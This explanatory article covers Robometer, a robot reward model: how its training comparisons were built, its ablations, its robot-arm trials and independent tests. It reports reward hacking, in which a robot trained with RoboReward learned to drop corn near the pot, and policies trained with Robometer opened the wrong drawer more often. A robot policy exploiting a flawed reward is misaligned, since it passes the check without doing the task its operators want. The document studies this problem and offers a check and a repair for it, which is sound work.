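A robot that trains with Robometer gets its reward from the progress output, and the program can ignore the preference output. The comparisons affect the reward only indirectly, because all three outputs draw on the same large network. To pick the better of two videos, that network has to detect things like a dropped cup, and the progress output can then use the same information.

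Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also tried the Bradley–Terry approach, which scores each video separately. It did much worse at ranking attempts in unfamiliar scenes, with a rank correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.64 for the network that reads both videos at once. They argue that reading both together lets the network compare them in detail.

### Comparisons without raters

Nobody watched pairs of videos to label them for Robometer. A program built the pairs in three ways.

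The first pairs a better attempt with a worse one at the same task, usually a success with a failure. The failed attempt needs only a failure label, not a progress curve. When recordings come with partial scores, the one with the higher score counts as the better attempt.

The second combines videos of two different tasks and shows the network only one of the instructions. The video that matches the instruction is labelled as preferred, and the network is trained to predict zero progress throughout the other. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, because otherwise the network might learn to recognise the laboratory and ignore the task.

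The third uses ReWiND's technique of playing part of a video backwards. The original video is preferred to the rewound one, and when the rewound video comes first in the pair, its progress labels fall.

These comparisons need no new preference labels, but they still depend on human work. People had already judged many of the attempts as successes, failures or something in between. The researchers also looked at ten videos from each data source to find where the task usually ended, which took about two minutes per source. In one dataset, the task was typically complete 70% of the way through the recording. Some sources were too inconsistent for progress labels, so the researchers used them only for comparisons, which still work if a successful video continues long after the task is complete.

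Automatic labels can also be wrong. A vision-language model supplied the success labels for one collection, in which many tasks were impossible in the scene or already under way in the first frame. Checks by a second model removed 45% of the collection.

### Eight frames each

Both videos in a pair have eight frames, however long the attempts lasted, because the network might otherwise learn to judge by length. For example, if failed attempts in a dataset usually run until a time limit, the network could predict most of the labels by picking the shorter video, regardless of what the robot does.

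Length also biases comparisons of text, and the 2020 summarisation team corrected for it statistically after collecting the comparisons. Cutting two answers to eight words each would not make the comparison fair, because the missing words are part of the answer. Video is far more redundant, so engineers can remove differences in length before training.

Eight evenly spaced frames from a one-minute video are more than eight seconds apart, so they can miss a robot hitting a glass and moving on. Pace also still has some effect, because a slow robot moves less from one frame to the next. Reducing that effect is sometimes a drawback, because a robot's owner may care about speed.

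While a robot is working, Robometer scores each moment from a few sampled frames, including the first and the current one. Its reward therefore depends on the past only through those frames, and the researchers warn that it may miss key events in very long tasks.

### What the comparisons added

The researchers trained versions of Robometer with and without each part to measure what it contributes, then tested them on recordings from scenes absent from the training data. The recordings included failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same tasks. The main measure is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Without ties, a value of 0.64 means that 82% of the pairs are in the right order.

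| Training | Ranking of attempts ($\tau$) | Final score, successes minus failures | Correlation with time in successful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

(The text of the paper gives the last ranking figure as 0.66, but its tables give 0.64.)

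The second row adds no failures, so the improvement from 0.31 to 0.54 comes from wrong instructions, rewound videos and comparison itself. In a separate test, leaving out rewound videos lowered the full model's ranking score from 0.64 to 0.48, more than leaving out either of the other kinds of pair.

The last column hardly changes because it measures whether the score rises steadily during a success, and the version trained only on progress labels already did that almost perfectly. A score based only on elapsed time would also do well on this measure. A team that tested its reward model only on successful videos would have concluded that comparisons weren't worth the effort.

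Robometer also ranked attempts better than RoboReward, whose smaller model scored 0.50. Part of that lead came from having more data, since Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data alone.

### Steering a robot through its noise

In the main robot trials, Robometer supplied rewards to a Franka arm controlled by π0, a pretrained flow-matching model like π0.5. The trials used DSRL (diffusion steering), which leaves π0 frozen and trains a small second policy to choose the random numbers that π0 turns into movements. Given the same camera image, one set of numbers might lead the gripper down from above, while another might send it into the side of a dish rack. The small policy learns which sets earn more reward.

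Steering works when the robot already succeeds sometimes, as π0 did in 20% of attempts at taking a bowl out of a tall dish rack and putting it on the table. It can't teach π0 a movement that no random numbers would produce.

The reward at each step was Robometer's progress estimate minus 1 until Robometer detected success, after which it was the full estimate. Without the subtraction, and ignoring discounting, a robot at a progress of 0.9 could earn 90 by hovering for 100 steps but only 1 by finishing, much like the robot that wandered instead of reaching the door.

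Robometer also determined when an attempt ended, so people only had to put the objects back. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, success had risen to 85%. With RoboReward's smaller model in its place, success reached 55%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap is six trials. If the two policies were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

The reward models' own errors are stronger evidence. During training, RoboReward reported 45 false successes and 6 real ones, often giving full marks when the robot moved the wrong object. Robometer reported 18 real successes and no false ones. The test put RoboReward at a disadvantage because its developers had built it to grade finished attempts, and a model that checks for success throughout an attempt has many chances to be wrong. With a 1% risk of a false alarm at each of 30 independent checks, about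 a quarter of attempts would end too early.

The second task had two stages, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on. Training with Robometer, which determined when the robot could move on to the lid, raised success from 20% to 70%, again over 20 trials, while training with RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the corn landed near the pot, which looks much like corn in the pot, so the robot could advance without getting it in. By the end of training, the robot was often dropping the corn into various parts of the dish rack, an example of reward hacking by a physical robot.

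### Tests by other researchers

Robometer has done less well in some independent tests. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested it on about 10,000 simulated attempts from each of four groups of tasks. It was nearly perfect on one group, noticeably worse on two and poor on the fourth, although its training data had included demonstrations from all four.

Liang, Lin and colleagues, who wrote the survey, tested 27 reward models and general-purpose models on 1,117 videos of real robots. Annotators had marked when each part of a task was completed and when it came undone. The researchers checked whether each model's score moved in the right direction from one second to the next. Robometer's score rose in 87% of the steps where the robot made progress, but fell in only 26% of those where it lost progress. Models that detected more of the losses generally raised many more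 false alarms, and no model detected losses reliably.

Training on rewound videos may be part of the reason. It teaches a model to give a lower score to a video played backwards, but a falling cup doesn't retrace the path of the hand that lifted it. Robometer did better when the robot undid something it had already achieved, catching more than half of those cases.

Robometer was also much better at judging finished attempts. Complete successes were about twice as common in the top tenth of its ranking as in a random sample. An engineer could therefore trust it more for sorting recordings than for rewarding each second of movement.

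The survey also tested views that hid the important part of the scene. In 2017, a person shown such a view could press "can't tell". None of the 27 models had that option, and many indicated progress even when the camera showed nothing relevant to the task.

The wording of an instruction can also change a model's score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, scored the same videos under several versions of the same instruction, such as "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". When they reworded actions as goals or goals as actions, the grade changed between failing and passing for 9% of videos with RoboReward's smaller model, 30% with GPT-5.1 and 61% with the worst general-purpose model. They didn't test Robometer, and the videos came from RoboReward's own benchmark, which probably helped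 RoboReward's model.

General-purpose models have improved since then. *D&A* (2026) separates describing a video from assessing it, and with GPT-6 Astra it scored 0.714 on Robometer's unseen-scene test, where Robometer scored 0.648. But public test videos can end up in training data, and the researchers suspect this happened with Gemini 4 Argon.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *FLORA* (2026), which introduces a newer reward model, takes the results for competing models from their original papers, and one of those models ranked 976 trajectories while the others ranked 567. According to *RoboValue* (2026), a model can track forward progress and tell successes from failures well and still have serious weaknesses.

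*TrustRoboReward* (2026) trains on both grades and comparisons, as Robometer trains on both progress labels and comparisons. In one of TrustRoboReward's examples, RoboReward's two models gave a 4 and a 5 to an attempt that deserved a 1.

### The wrong drawer

An accurate reward model can still teach a robot the wrong behavior. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer's success estimate as the reward. Success rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. RoboReward's larger model caused the same problem as Robometer.

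The researchers then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer looked good by success rate and overall accuracy, but both measures hid its difficulty in recognizing when the robot had chosen the wrong drawer. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of those failures, the robot achieved very little. When the failure was a wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

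The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains the result when applied to whole kinds of attempt. Successes had an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and the remaining failures about 0.18. If every attempt had the average score for its kind, a penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ would raise successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. Wrong-drawer attempts score almost as high as successes, so both become more common while attempts that achieve nothing become less common. With stronger optimization, the highest-scoring behaviour dominates, and in some of the other simulated runs wrong-drawer attempts displaced successes.

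In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments with text, too much optimization eventually lowered the gold score. Here, by contrast, the robot gets better at its task, though one particular mistake also becomes more common.

Luo and colleagues turned the explanation into a check that engineers can make before training. They run the untrained policy, sort its attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and score them all. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace, training will probably make them more common. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made the prediction in advance in seven. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube next to a similar decoy. The check predicted that training would increase decoy stacking in one of three arrangements, and there it rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other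 two it fell to zero.

They also found a repair. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, renders the images again and uses Robometer to rescore the attempt. The average score for opening the wrong drawer then falls from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded about as often as before. The repair needs a simulator, but the check doesn't, because a person can sort the videos from one round of attempts by hand. A round had 120 to 512 videos in these studies, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run.
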